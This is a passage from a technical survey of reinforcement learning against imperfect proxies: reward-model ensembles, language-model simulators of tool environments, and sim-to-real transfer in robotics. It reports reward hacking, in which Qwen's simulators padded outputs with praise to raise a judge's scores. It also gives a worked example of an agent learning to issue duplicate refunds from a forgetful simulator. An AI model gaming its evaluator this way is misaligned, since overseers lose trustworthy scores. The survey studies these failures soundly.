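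| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | – |

Without a penalty, every policy ended up far below its base policy. The advantage of χ² was largest on the glucose task, where small changes accumulate. It was small for a language model that answers a single prompt, which has no later states to drift into. Choosing the best penalty strength requires measuring the real return, so a designer without such measurements would probably get somewhat worse results than these.

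### Ensembles of reward models

Another response to overoptimisation is to train several reward models and treat their scores as unreliable when they differ. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) compares three ways of combining the scores of five models: the mean, the lowest, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance.

Suppose five reward models score one response 9, 1, 1, 1 and 1, and all give another response a 2. The first response has the higher mean, 2.6 to 2, because of a single outlier. It ranks below the second if the designer uses the lowest score, 1 to 2, or subtracts half the variance from the mean, −2.5 to 2.

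*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) shows that all three rules approximate one formula, −λ log(average of exp(−r/λ)). The average is over the possible values of the reward r, and λ is the weight of the KL penalty. The formula approaches the mean as λ grows and the lowest score as λ shrinks. In between, it is roughly the mean minus the variance divided by 2λ.

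Coste and colleagues used a gold model with 7 billion parameters and proxies that were mostly much smaller. In some tests they reversed a quarter of the labels, because human annotators typically agree with each other only 60 to 75 percent of the time. Under best-of-n with up to 12,500 responses, using the ensemble's lowest score or penalising variance among its scores did not lead to overoptimisation, but using the mean did when the labels were noisy. Ensembles improved the final gold score by up to about 30 percent with clean labels and 75 percent with noisy ones.

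The ensembles were less effective under reinforcement learning, where they reduced overoptimisation but prevented it only when combined with a small KL penalty (weight 0.01). A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which noticeably lowered performance, so the penalty worked better with an ensemble than alone.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less favourable conclusion about ensembles using human preference data. In some of their ensembles, as in those of Coste and colleagues, the members shared the same pretraining (the initial training on general text) and differed only in the random seed for the later training on preferences. In others, each member had its own pretraining run. On a summarisation task with best-of-n, the win rate over the starting policy was 85.3 percent with a single reward model, 87.3 percent with a shared-pretraining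 ensemble, and 90 percent with a separate-pretraining ensemble.

Even when the members of the ensemble were pretrained separately, they all shared some faults. When the researchers trained an assistant to be helpful, about half its answers were lists, compared with 8 percent of the answers in the preference data. Training for quality doubled the length of summaries. Training for factual accuracy made them shorter and led them to leave out numbers, since a summary with fewer details contains fewer mistakes.

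An ensemble of reward models, like MOReL's detector for unreliable world models, cannot detect an error that all its members make. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that networks trained on the same preferences tend to extrapolate in the same direction far from the data, so their agreement is most misleading there, where a warning would be most useful. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) also subtracts an uncertainty estimate from the reward in best-of-n, but designs the estimate to flag responses unlike the policy's typical ones.

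Evaluating a policy with a model trained on the same preference data as its reward model can hide the reward model's errors. Eisenstein and colleagues first judged their policies with a larger reward model trained on the same data. When they used a separate language model that had not seen those data, they found more cases in which further reinforcement learning had made the responses worse.

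## Language models as simulated environments

A reward model scores a single response, but an agent that handles refunds or edits spreadsheets takes many steps, calling software tools and reading what they return. Designers can train such an agent without running the software by using a second language model, the simulator, to write the tools' replies. The simulator often sets the reward too.

### What the simulator reads and writes

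Simia, the system in *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training*, uses OpenAI's o4-mini as the simulator. Its prompt contains the tools' specifications, the format of their replies, the episode so far and one recorded episode as an example. When the agent calls a tool, o4-mini checks whether the call is valid. It returns an error message if the call is invalid, and otherwise writes a reply the tool might have given. In customer-service tasks, it copies matching details from the example episode, invents plausible ones when none match, and writes the customer's messages.

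o4-mini reads the whole episode after it ends and gives a reward of 1 for success or 0 for failure. Its instructions for office tasks tell it not to rely on the agent's claim that it has finished. In customer service tasks, an agent that satisfies the customer by breaking the company's rules should get 0.

Designers can also specify the starting state and particular events. In an example from the Qwen Team's *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), the simulator must imitate a computer with only 2 GB of free disk space. When the agent tries to install a large program, the download should finish but the installation should fail for lack of space.

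Real software keeps its state outside the conversation. A shop's refund program, for example, writes each refund to a database, later calls read from the same database, and a test can check its final contents. A simulator like Simia's works out the current state from the text in its prompt every time it replies. This makes it easy to set up and reset, and its mistakes don't cost real customers money. However, its later replies can contradict earlier ones because no stored record keeps them consistent.

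### A forgotten refund

Suppose an agent works for a shop that refunds each order only once. A customer reports a broken kettle, the agent calls the refund tool, and the simulator returns a message that the shop has refunded £40. Several messages later, the customer complains that the money has not arrived, and the agent looks up the order. The simulator copies the order from its example episode, in which nobody had asked for a refund, so the record shows £0 refunded. The agent refunds another £40. The simulated customer is satisfied, and the judge gives a reward of 1 based on the latest record.

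In the shop's own software, the order would show the first refund, and the tool would reject the second.

What the agent learns depends on how often the simulator forgets. Call this fraction of episodes q. When the simulator remembers, explaining that the money is on its way earns 1 and a second refund earns 0. When it forgets, a second refund earns 1, and explaining earns 1 only half the time because it contradicts the record. Three possible habits then have these average rewards:

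| Habit | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Always refund again | q |
| Always explain | 1 − q/2 |
| Check the record, and refund again only if it shows no refund | 1 |

Always refunding earns more than always explaining only if the simulator forgets in more than two thirds of episodes. Checking the record earns the full reward however often the simulator forgets, so training favours it even when forgetting is rare, although at q = 0.05 its advantage over always explaining is only 0.025.

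The agent therefore learns to rely on the latest record rather than on its own earlier actions. This is harmless in software that updates records immediately. In a shop where refunds take a day to appear, the agent would issue the same refund twice. A test on software without that delay would not reveal the problem.

### How well simulators keep track of changes

*EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) measured this kind of error on 400 tool calls from 167 environments that exist as executable code. For each call, a model is given the complete records from before the call, the call itself and the tool's code, and has to predict the tool's reply and every change to the records. The researchers ran the code to get the correct answers, then checked separately whether the predicted reply and the resulting records matched them exactly.

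They tested seven models with extended reasoning switched off, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GLM-5. The table gives the percentage of exact matches.

| Changes to the records | Calls | GLM-5, reply | GLM-5, records | All seven models, records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 77 | 100 | 99–100 |
| 1–2 | 50 | 94 | 44 | 22–50 |
| 3–6 | 200 | 81.5 | 14 | 8.5–17.5 |
| 7–12 | 50 | 70 | 28 | 4–28 |

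The models almost never changed records that should have stayed the same, but they usually failed when several records had to change at once. A refund, for example, might change the order's status, the amount refunded and the payment log, which would put it in the third row. Some models did better on the largest updates because these often repeat one simple change many times.

The most worrying errors for training are those the agent cannot see. On calls with at least three changes, four of the models still gave exactly the right reply in 50 to 64 percent of the cases where they got the records wrong. In those cases, the agent would have no sign of a problem until a later call depended on the corrupted records.

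These scores probably overstate the harm in part, because some records include the time when the code ran, which no model can predict exactly and which may not matter for training. But the test is also too easy, because it supplies the correct records before every call, while Simia's simulator has to reconstruct them from the conversation. Simia also uses a reasoning model. The benchmark is therefore better evidence of what kinds of mistakes simulators make than of how often they make them during training.

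Liu, Hui and colleagues also trained a 4-billion-parameter model specifically for this task. It got the records right on 45.3 percent of all calls, compared with 42.3 percent for the best of the seven larger models. Its advantage was on calls with one to four changes. When they used it to help generate new environments, 204 passed a quality check, up from 191. They note that the check resembles the model's training data, and that passing it does not show that agents learn better in those environments.

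### Simia's results in office software

Simia first trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to imitate complete imaginary episodes written by GPT-5 and o4-mini. It then trained the model further with reinforcement learning, either in o4-mini's simulation of office software or in the software itself. The imaginary episodes were meant to cover work across several applications, but the reinforcement-learning tasks needed only one. The test tasks, from a benchmark called OfficeBench, needed two or three applications and ran in the real environment.

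| Training | Two applications (% solved) | Three applications (% solved) |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 27.5 | 10.9 |
| Imitation of simulated episodes | 57.8 | 27.3 |
| Imitation, then real software | 60.8 | 28.6 |
| Imitation, then simulator | 64.7 | 34.5 |

Imitation produced most of the improvement. Reinforcement learning in the simulator then beat reinforcement learning in the software by 4 to 6 percentage points. The reported percentages are consistent with about 50 tasks in each test, so this lead amounts to two or three tasks.

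*Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training* gives an example that may explain the lead. When an agent made a scheduling mistake, the real software returned a fixed failure message, while the simulator returned an explanation that the event overlapped with a lunch break. The simulator may have trained agents better because it was less realistic, like Ferreira and colleagues' evolved environments. Its prompt for office tasks also helped, since it included a field for the task's test data.

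Reinforcement learning helped less in customer service. On τ²-Bench, which covers airline and retail tasks, Qwen3-8B scored 23.8 originally, 49.3 after imitation and 51.0 after reinforcement learning in the simulator. The researchers did not compare this with training in the real environment, because τ²-Bench also needs a simulated customer, which GPT-4.1 played in the final test.

### DreamGym's results on three benchmarks

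Simia prompts an existing model. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) at Meta instead trained a simulator for their system, DreamGym, in *Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis*. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on recorded episodes to reason about an action's effects, then write the next state and the reward. The simulator works with simplified text, such as a list of products instead of a web page's full code. Before each prediction, the system looks up similar past experiences and adds them to the prompt.

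They trained three agents entirely in this simulator and three on 80,000 real transitions, using GRPO, an algorithm that reinforces attempts that score above the average for the same task. They then tested all six in the real environments: WebShop (an online shop), ALFWorld (household tasks) and WebArena (working copies of websites). Each cell gives the success rate in percent after real training, then after simulated training.

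| Test | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 62.1 / 59.3 | 65.0 / 63.9 | 66.1 / 68.3 |
| ALFWorld | 65.3 / 62.1 | 70.9 / 66.3 | 79.8 / 71.0 |
| WebArena | 7.3 / 13.3 | 6.1 / 9.1 | 6.1 / 12.7 |

The WebShop result is the most convincing. Agents trained in the simulator scored close to those trained in the real environment, and roughly double the 32 to 35 percent that agents reached by imitating 20,000 recorded transitions. On ALFWorld, however, agents trained by imitation alone scored 61.7, 68.0 and 71.8 percent, so reinforcement learning in the simulator added almost nothing.

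On WebArena, agents trained in simulation outperformed agents trained on the real websites, but only by 5 to 11 of the 165 test tasks. The agents trained on the real websites were also at a disadvantage, because the researchers could run only four servers and WebArena's checker scored some attempts incorrectly. Chen and colleagues write that agents trained in DreamGym succeeded on more than 30 percent of WebArena tasks, but their results table shows at most 14.5 percent. The 30 percent figure appears to be a relative improvement over other methods.

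The paper's table lists zero real data for simulated training, but this excludes the recordings used to train the simulator. Those came to between 3,600 and 5,200 episodes for each benchmark, or roughly 36,000 to 52,000 transitions at about ten steps per episode. Simulated training still saves real data if one simulator trains many agents, and an ablation on WebShop got above 50 percent with a simulator trained on 10,000 transitions.

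Removing the reasoning before each prediction lowered success from 63.9 to 55.8 percent on WebShop and from 13.3 to 7.3 percent on WebArena.

Chen and colleagues also prove a version of the simulation lemma and conclude that a simulator needs accurate rewards and consistent transitions but not a faithful copy of the original states. This conclusion goes further than the proof, because the bound still includes the transition error. The simulator therefore has to reproduce transitions accurately within the simplified text. The forgotten refund would count as an error under this bound, but a missing page header would not.

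### Generating tasks of the right difficulty

A simulator can also produce new tasks, which matters because an agent learns little from tasks it always solves or always fails. If the agent solves a task with probability p and the reward is 0 or 1, the variance of the reward is p(1 − p). This is 0.25 at p = 0.5, 0.09 at p = 0.9 and zero when p is 0 or 1. DreamGym uses this variance to choose which tasks to create variations of, and removing its task generator lowered the success rate on WebShop from 63.9 to 57.3 percent.

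Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *GenEnv*, trained the task generator itself. They started both the agent and the generator from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The generator writes a batch of tasks with a way to check the answers, the agent attempts them, and the generator's reward is

exp(−β(p̂ − 0.5)²)

Here p̂ is the agent's success rate on the batch, and β sets how sharply the reward falls as p̂ moves away from 0.5. The generator writes tasks and does not simulate the tools' responses turn by turn, although Guo and colleagues call it an environment simulator.

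The agent averaged 53.6 on five benchmarks, compared with 33.0 for the original model and 34.7 for the best of three other specialised 7-billion-parameter agents. The largest gain was on ALFWorld, from 14.2 to 54.5. But Guo and colleagues split ALFWorld's episodes into single steps for testing, and scored each turn of the function-calling benchmark BFCL independently. The results therefore show that the agent chose better individual actions on tasks from outside the generator, but not whether it could complete a whole episode in which its early mistakes affect later steps.

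Training on the base dataset accounts for some of the improvement over the original model. A fairer comparison is with a version whose generator also wrote new tasks throughout training but received no difficulty reward. GenEnv beat that version by 12.3 percent. GenEnv also scored 0.458 on validation tasks, against 0.438 for a model trained on about 3.3 times as much synthetic data, which Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote in advance.

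The difficulty reward can also be high when the generator's answer keys are wrong. If the agent answers every task correctly but half the keys are wrong, p̂ is 0.5 and the generator gets the highest possible reward. The formula cannot distinguish these tasks from difficult ones, so the answer keys need a separate check, such as code that verifies them.

### Simulators that follow detailed instructions

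Alibaba's Qwen Team trained its simulators on more than 10 million recorded interactions with terminals, search engines, phones and other systems. In the last stage of training, a judge model scored the simulators' predictions. The simulators learned to raise their scores by adding praise to their output, such as by stating that an operation had filled in every field correctly. The team reduced this reward hacking by checking some predictions with code and instructing the judge to require exact matches where only one answer is correct.

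The team then used its largest simulator to train an agent based on Qwen3.5-35B, and tested the agent on real tools.

| Benchmark | Before | Simulator without control instructions | Simulator with control instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool Decathlon | 32.4 | 31.5 | 36.1 |
| MCPMark | 21.5 | 24.6 | 33.8 |

The control instructions describe the hidden state, such as database contents and permissions, and specify when the simulator should return an error or withhold part of a result. *Qwen-AgentWorld* attributes the weak results without these instructions to a lack of grounding, meaning the simulator had too little information to reply faithfully. That is plausible, but the instructions also made the tasks harder in useful ways, and the experiment does not separate the two effects.

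An agent trained on a simulated search engine may also learn invented search results as facts. The team therefore made the whole world fictional. Each of the 1,000 training environments has a database of 300 to 500 rows of invented facts, such as a smartphone ranking for 2029, so the agent cannot answer from memory and is less likely to confuse what it reads with real facts.

Agents trained in these worlds did well on WideSearch, a benchmark of real search tasks that scores the accuracy of each item in a table. Over the first 60 training steps, the agent trained in simulation reached 50.3 percent, compared with 45.6 percent for one trained with a live search engine. Training in simulation raised a much larger agent's score from 70.1 to 74.0 percent.

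The two smaller agents also developed different habits. The simulator was designed to leave full answers out of its search summaries, so the agent trained with it went from opening 2.5 pages per task to 4. The agent trained with the live search engine, where summaries often contained enough information, went from 2.5 pages to 1.5. Opening more pages seems to have helped on WideSearch, but it would waste time on tasks that a summary can answer. An agent can evidently carry a simulator's peculiarities into real use, whether or not the designers intended them.

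### Four places where simulation and reality can differ

In *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) propose borrowing a framework from robotics. They define the gap as an agent's score in simulation minus its score in the real environment, and divide its causes into four groups.

| Source of the gap | Example for a robot | Example for a tool-using agent |
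|---|---|---|
| Observation | Noisy sensors | Typing errors, or requests in another language |
| Action | Motors that respond late | Several tools with similar names |
| Transition | Inaccurate physics | Timeouts and incomplete replies |
| Reward | A goal only partly specified | Fees and delays that the score ignores |

A designer can change one of these at a time while keeping the correct action the same, and see which change lowers the score. The designer can then apply remedies from robotics, such as domain randomisation, to the part that failed.

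Their main evidence concerns observation and comes from a study of tool calls. GPT-5's error rate in that study rose from 13.5 percent with English requests to 28.5 percent with Chinese requests, and Qwen3-Next-80B's rose from 5.5 to 46.5 percent. The models often understood the request and chose the right tool, but filled in Chinese values where the software expected English. All five models tested made fewer errors in Igbo than in Chinese, although Igbo is far rarer online, so unfamiliarity with the language is unlikely to be the main cause.

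This shows that a test in English can miss a serious weakness, but not that training in a simulator caused it. Liu, Chen and colleagues report no comparable measurements for the other three groups. The groups also overlap. For example, the forgotten refund is a transition error that gives the agent a false observation and then a wrong reward, so correcting only the judge would leave the false record in place.

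### Cheap variety against repeated mistakes

The best argument for simulators is that they can cover far more situations than designers could build by hand. From a small set of recordings, the Qwen Team generated 4,000 training environments in the style of OpenClaw, a platform for agents that handle email, files and scheduling. Training in them raised an agent's score from 65.4 to 69.7 on one benchmark and from 47.9 to 55.0 on another. But variety alone was not enough. When a general-purpose model, Qwen3.6-Plus, replaced the specially trained simulator, the agent's scores after training were 66.7 and 47.8.

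Agents trained on real software can be fragile too. *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?* (2026) examined how trained agents cope with changes such as error messages, empty replies and renamed tools. When the researchers replaced a simulated distance calculator with a live mapping service and retrained the agents on its replies, the agents showed the same patterns of failure. The test covered only one tool, but it suggests that some weaknesses that might be blamed on simulation come from training on too narrow a range of situations.

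Direct evidence also supports the objection that agents learn the simulator's mistakes. *LOGIGEN* (2026) reports an experiment in which a language model played the user. With the model's temperature at 0.1, which makes its replies predictable, the agent earned higher training rewards, and earned them sooner, than at 1.0. But its real competence got worse as it adapted to that model's way of writing. The researchers detected this by testing the agents with a different model, GPT-4.1, as the user. Ha and Schmidhuber's Doom agents had the same problem at low temperatures.

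As in Doom, more randomness does not correct a simulator's systematic errors, such as regularly leaving out a side effect of a tool call. Switching simulators helps only if the new one doesn't make the same error. *EnvACE* (2026) instead has the agent predict each tool's reply during training. This removes the need for a separate simulator, but if the agent misunderstands a tool, its predicted reply may confirm the misunderstanding.

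The objection therefore seems stronger for stateful tasks such as refunds than for search, where most calls only read information. The obvious remedy is to leave less to the language model. In *ParaAgent* (2026), ordinary rules first reject invalid calls. A model fine-tuned on 241,949 real requests and replies then answers the valid ones, and a cache stores replies for reuse. The cache makes replies more consistent, but if it matches requests only by their wording, it could return an order's old balance after a refund.

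A small database would solve that problem more directly, with code recording each refund and the language model writing only the customer's messages. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* lists such combinations of code and neural networks among promising research directions. These combinations lose some of the savings, because somebody has to write and test code for every tool that changes the records.

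## Using limited real experience to correct a proxy

When training an agent in the real environment is impractical, designers can usually still collect some experience there. They can use a few hours on a physical robot to learn which parts of a simulator to vary, gather data for correcting the simulator's rewards, or test the finished policy. Most of the evidence comes from robotics, where the proxy is usually a hand-written physics simulator, but the main ideas also apply to learned models.

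### Training across many versions of a simulator

Domain randomisation trains one policy on many versions of a simulator, in the hope that the real environment resembles one of them. The designer repeatedly draws new values for properties such as mass, friction, motor strength and sensor delay.

*GzDRL* (2026) tests this on a simulated quadrotor that balances a pendulum. Every ten episodes, the program drew new values for the mass, inertia and motor response times, each within 10 percent of normal. The resulting policy scored 398 in training, compared with 428 for a policy trained on one fixed simulator. But on 1,000 test episodes with varied physics, the policy trained on varied values scored 643 and the fixed-simulator policy scored 440. These tests also ran in simulation, so they don't show that either policy could fly a real quadrotor.

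*Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot* (2026) reports results from both simulation and a physical robot. In a simulator without random variation, a policy trained without randomisation stayed upright about as often as the other policies and was only slightly slower. On the real bicycle, policies trained without randomisation fell immediately because of strong vibrations. The simulated test did not reveal this problem because it left out the same variation as the training.

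Real trials can also show what to randomise. In *HuMBLE* (2026), researchers added rough ground to the simulator because a humanoid robot's ankles were too stiff when they first ran the final policy on the hardware. *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation* (2026) compares randomised factors for robots that act on camera images and instructions. Varying the camera position and table height improved real-world success the most, while varying only the background or lighting helped much less.

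### The cost of caution

A policy that has to work in every version of a simulator may be too cautious for the real task. Suppose the designers of the can-collecting robot don't know β, the chance that it can search on a low battery without running out of power. They set β to 0.5 in half the training episodes and 0.95 in the rest. Always searching earns 13.8 at β = 0.5 and 18.6 at β = 0.95, an average of 16.2. Recharging whenever the battery is low earns 16.9 in both cases, so training picks it. This policy earns 3.1 more than always searching if the true β is 0.5, but 1.7 less if it is 0.95.

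Ten real searches on a low battery would usually be enough to tell β = 0.5 from β = 0.95, since the battery would die about five times in the first case and rarely more than once in the second. For tasks that need precision, *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) recommends measuring the important properties first, then randomising only around the remaining uncertainty.

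Ranges can also be too narrow. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026) compares three settings by how far a humanoid's forward speed strayed from the commanded speed. Narrow ranges gave the largest typical error, at 0.35 metres per second, compared with 0.27 for wide ranges and 0.20 for ranges tuned for the robot. *Physical AI* (2026) describes another approach, which is to widen each range automatically once the policy copes with the current one.

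Randomisation can't help much if no setting of the simulator resembles reality. Wagenmaker and colleagues varied the table's friction and added sensor noise when they trained their puck-pushing policy, and it still failed on the real robot.

### Correcting the reward for wrong dynamics

Designers often don't know which properties of a proxy are wrong. Eysenbach, Chaudhari and colleagues (2020), in *Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning*, used a small amount of real data to change the reward instead of the simulator. Their method, DARC, trains the agent in the proxy with the reward

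r(s, a) + log p_real(s′|s, a) − log p_proxy(s′|s, a)

The correction is zero for a transition that is equally likely in both environments and negative for one that is more likely in the proxy, so the agent loses reward for relying on the proxy's mistakes. The stated aim of *Maintaining the illusion of reality* (Eysenbach, 2020) is for an agent to avoid actions that would reveal which environment it is in.

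The designer doesn't know either probability, so DARC estimates their ratio with two classifiers, networks that guess whether data came from the real environment or the proxy. One classifier sees the state, the action and the next state. The other sees only the state and the action. By Bayes' rule,

p(real|s, a, s′) / p(proxy|s, a, s′) = [p_real(s′|s, a) / p_proxy(s′|s, a)] × [p(real|s, a) / p(proxy|s, a)]

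The correction is the log odds given s, a and s′, minus the log odds given only s and a.

In the can-collecting robot's faulty battery model, β is 0.95 instead of the true 0.5. Suppose the data contain 1,000 low-battery searches from the proxy and 100 from the real office.

| Result of the search | Proxy | Real | Odds that it is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery survives | 950 | 50 | 0.053 |
| Battery dies | 50 | 50 | 1 |
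| Either | 1,000 | 100 | 0.1 |

When the battery survives, the correction is log 0.053 − log 0.1 = −0.64, which equals log(0.5/0.95). When it dies, the correction is log 1 − log 0.1 = +2.30. The battery survives 95 percent of searches in the proxy, so the average correction is −0.49 per search. A penalty of slightly more than 0.3 is enough to make recharging the better policy, so this correction is large enough.

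With only the classifier that sees the next state, the correction for a surviving battery would be −2.94, mostly because the data contain fewer real searches. In Eysenbach and colleagues' experiments, leaving out the other classifier made performance considerably worse.

Whether the correction is large enough also depends on the scale of the rewards. If every reward were ten times as large, the robot would need a penalty of about 3, but the average correction would still be 0.49. A designer can give the correction more weight. In *Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning via Domain Adaptation and Reward Augmented Imitation* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2024), this usually made the proxy and real returns more alike but lowered the real return.

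### When the proxy allows what reality forbids

Eysenbach and colleagues tested DARC on simulated robots, using a second simulator as the real environment. In three tasks, one of the robot's joints worked in the proxy but was disabled in the real environment. In the fourth, the real environment contained an obstacle that the proxy lacked. DARC collected one real transition for every ten in the proxy. On three of the four tasks, it matched or beat the final performance of training directly in the real environment, with 5 to 10 times fewer real transitions. On the two simplest robots, ordinary fine-tuning in the real environment did about as well.

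These tasks suit the method because the agent can find another way to succeed. If the proxy is missing a wall, an agent that walks through where the wall should be receives a large penalty and learns to go around. If every good policy in the proxy depends on the wall being missing, the penalties can discourage those policies but can't provide a better one.

The proxy also needs some randomness. If both environments are deterministic and differ slightly, the exact next state in the proxy has probability zero in the real environment, and the logarithm of that probability is minus infinity. Eysenbach and colleagues suggest adding noise to the proxy.

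If the best real policy earns about as much in the proxy as in reality, DARC is guaranteed a real return within 4R_max√(ε/2) of the best, counting a bonus for varied actions. Here R_max is the largest possible return and ε limits the total KL divergence between the real and proxy dynamics along an episode. Even at ε = 0.02, the guarantee allows a loss of 40 percent of R_max, so the experiments are more informative than the bound.

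### When reality allows what the proxy forbids

DARC can't reward transitions that never occur in the proxy. Guo and colleagues tested this by disabling a joint of the HalfCheetah robot in the proxy but not in the real environment. In another test, gravity was 1.5 times as strong in the real environment as in the proxy.

| Mismatch | DARC, proxy return | DARC, real return | DARAIL, real return | Best real return |
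|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint disabled in proxy | 6,995 | 4,133 | 7,067 | 8,543 |
| Stronger real gravity | 4,897 | 653 | 4,093 | 6,894 |

If a joint is disabled only in the proxy, commands to it have no effect there, so the agent learns arbitrary ones, which then move the joint in the real environment. If the joint is instead disabled only in the real environment, DARC learns to send it almost no command, and the robot behaves the same way in both environments. The agent probably can't avoid a difference in gravity this way, because stronger gravity affects nearly every movement.

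DARAIL, Guo and colleagues' own method, starts with DARC's behaviour in the proxy. It then trains a new policy to reproduce the same sequence of states in the real environment, using different actions where necessary. DARAIL usually did better than DARC, but when gravity in the real environment was halved, the Ant robot scored 2,058 with DARC and 990 with DARAIL.

Later methods change the data instead of the reward. *Cross-Domain Offline Policy Adaptation via Selective Transition Correction* (2026) replaces actions in the proxy's recordings with ones more likely to cause the same transitions in reality. *MOBODY* (2025) learns a model of the real dynamics from both proxy and real recordings, on the grounds that filtering data or correcting rewards does little to explore the real environment.

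### Using a simulator only to reduce noise

A biased simulator can also improve an estimate of an agent's average real return without biasing it. Suppose 20 real episodes have an average return of 52. The designer repeats them in a simulator from the same starting situations, and the average is 63. A very large number of ordinary simulated episodes average 60. The 20 situations were apparently 3 points easier than usual, so the corrected estimate is 49. If the simulator added another 30 points to every episode, the simulated averages would be 93 and 90, and the correction would still be 3.

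Statisticians call this a control variate. With the best weighting, it multiplies the variance of the estimate by 1 − ρ², where ρ is the correlation between real and simulated results. At ρ = 0.9, 20 real episodes with the correction give as precise an estimate as about 105 without it.

In *Simulation-aided Reinforcement Learning with Control Variates*, Hemo, Sefi and colleagues (2026) applied this to the errors from which an agent learns its value estimates. On a simulated humanoid, their method was more accurate than real data alone at every amount of real data tested. Simply mixing real and simulated data was more accurate than their method with the least real data, but less accurate after about 2,000 real samples. In later tests of fine-tuning, the method's advantage was clearest when the simulator was least accurate. The method requires resetting the simulator to states from the real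 environment, which is difficult if sensors don't reveal the full state.

Simply mixing simulated and real data can still work well. *Physical AI* describes a study in which adding simulated data raised robots' real-world performance by 38 percent on average. The best policies could distinguish simulated inputs from real ones, the opposite of what DARC aims for. This may have helped them learn from the simulator without copying behaviour that worked only there.

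### Transferring exploration instead of a solution

When direct transfer failed on the puck task, Wagenmaker and colleagues transferred exploration policies instead. They reasoned that exploring often requires less precision than solving a task. A policy might push a puck in the wrong direction, for example, and still reveal how it slides.

A kind of combination lock illustrates this. The agent chooses between two actions at each step, and it reaches the state that reveals the best policy only by choosing one particular action every time. If that takes 19 steps, random actions succeed on average once in 524,288 episodes. The simulator is wrong only about what happens at the end, so the policy that is best in the simulator always picks the other action and never gets there. A policy trained to explore the simulator reaches the state directly.

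Their theorem covers environments whose transition probabilities depend on d features of the state and action. Suppose each episode has H steps, the agent has A possible actions, and the simulator misplaces at most a fraction ε_sim of the probability at each step. If

ε_sim ≤ λ/(64dHA³)

the method finds a policy within ε of the best real return, with probability at least 1 − δ, after

T ≥ c × (d²H¹⁶/ε⁸) × log(H|F|/δ)

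real episodes. Here λ measures how well policies can cover every feature in the simulator, |F| is the number of candidate value functions, and c is a constant. The simulator must have the same states, actions and rewards as the real environment, and its features must be known. The candidate functions must also include the result of updating any of them by one step in either environment.

The number of episodes needed grows as a power of H, whereas transferring the simulator's best policy and adding random actions can require exponentially many. But the condition on the simulator is strict. With d = 10, H = 20, A = 4 and λ at its maximum of 0.1, ε_sim can be at most about one in 8 million. By the simulation lemma, the simulator's best policy would then lose at most 0.0001 out of a possible 20. The theorem therefore covers only small improvements to a near-optimal policy, and doesn't explain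 why the method helps when direct transfer fails completely.

The experiments are better evidence for that. In a simulated task of touching a ball with chopsticks, the two environments differed in control frequency and the allowed range of movement. An agent that learned from exploration data solved the task, while one that learned from the simulator policy's data never found any reward. In a simulated hammering task, exploration data led to faster learning and a higher final success rate.

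For the real puck task, the researchers trained 15 exploration policies for 20 million simulated steps, rewarding each for making progress on the task and for behaving differently from the others. The simulator's own policy failed in every run, even with fine-tuning on the real robot. If the two methods were equally good, a split as extreme as six successes to none would occur in about one in 460 experiments.

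### Estimating the gap during training

It would help to know how wrong a simulator is before relying on its data. Lin and Sun trained networks to convert simulated and real states into a shared code, and a mapping from a state's real code to its simulated code. If the two environments behave alike, the mapping should hardly change the codes, so the average distance it moves them is an estimate of the gap between the environments.

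They tested this on HalfCheetah, treating the standard version as real and altering the simulator's gravity, torso length or thigh length. The table shows the estimates from one set of recordings.

| Altered property | 1.05× | 1.1× | 1.5× | 2× |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gravity | 0.4 | 3.5 | 6.7 | 20.7 |
| Torso length | 3.1 | 2.6 | 9.6 | 30.8 |
| Thigh length | 13.4 | 0.8 | 247.8 | 385.0 |

The estimates generally rise with the size of the change, but they don't reliably measure how much the change lowers a policy's return. When thigh length and gravity are each set to 1.5 times their standard values, the estimate for thigh length is 37 times that for gravity. Yet when Lin and Sun moved a policy from the standard setup to the altered ones, its return fell more with stronger gravity (from 11,810 to 4,895) than with longer thighs (to 8,037).

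Training on the shared code did not solve the problem either. When the simulator was off by 5 or 10 percent, agents trained on the shared code had lower real returns than agents trained without it in all 12 comparisons. When the simulator was off by 50 or 100 percent, they did better in six of 12. At these larger errors, both kinds of agent did worse than one trained only on the real recordings, so ignoring the simulator would have been the best choice.

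### How many real tests are enough

Suppose a policy fails in a fraction p of real episodes, independently each time. The chance that it passes n tests without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 gives the highest failure rate that n clean tests leave plausible at 95 percent confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because −log 0.05 is very nearly 3.

| Tests without a failure | Exact limit on failure rate | 3/n |
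|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 30% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

By the same calculation, a designer who wants a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one failure needs 29 tests if the policy fails 10 percent of the time, and 299 if it fails 1 percent of the time. At five minutes per test, 300 tests take 25 hours and 3,000 take 250 hours. If one of n tests fails, the upper limit on the failure rate rises to about 4.7/n, so the designer needs roughly 470 tests to support a limit of 1 percent.

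For the six successful puck runs, the exact upper limit on the failure rate is 39 percent. These results strongly suggest that exploration transfer beats direct transfer on this task, but another training run could still have a substantial chance of failing.

Each test gives more information if researchers record more than success or failure. The bicycle robot's researchers measured how far it rode before falling in 79 runs over four days. Two runs ended with the bicycle balancing in place. The researchers used the Kaplan–Meier estimate, a statistical method that still counts these runs as evidence that the bicycle hadn't fallen by the distance it had reached.

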